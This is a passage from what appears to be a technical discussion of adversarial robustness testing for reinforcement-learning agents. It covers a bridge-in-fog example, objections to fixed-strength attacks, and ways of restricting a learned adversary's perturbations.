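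A learned adversary can also reveal weaknesses that matter in ordinary conditions. Nakanishi and colleagues describe an agent that can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. The narrow bridge is better in clear weather, but the wide one may be safer in fog. If fog caused a fatal misstep on 1% of steps and the narrow bridge took 20 steps, the agent would fall in about 18% of crossings even without an attacker. An adversary that plans ahead benefits from steering the agent towards the narrow bridge, so it can expose this risk sooner than random tests would.

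Schott and colleagues object to fixed-strength attacks mainly because such attacks can destroy the reward signal an agent learns from. This is a problem for training, but a test doesn't change the victim, so even a very strong attack can't harm its learning.

Where the standard test is unrealistic, the developer can restrict the adversary's options and still let it learn. The perturbation set can allow changes to only one sensor, or exclude physically impossible readings. The developer can also limit the number of steps the adversary attacks, provided the adversary's state includes how many attacks remain. Each restriction can raise the agent's worst-case return but never lower it, and the result is closer to what the developer wants to measure. Restricting the adversary to natural-looking errors is much harder to justify if someone has both a motive to attack the system and access to its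 observations, because that attacker will use any perturbation the system accepts.
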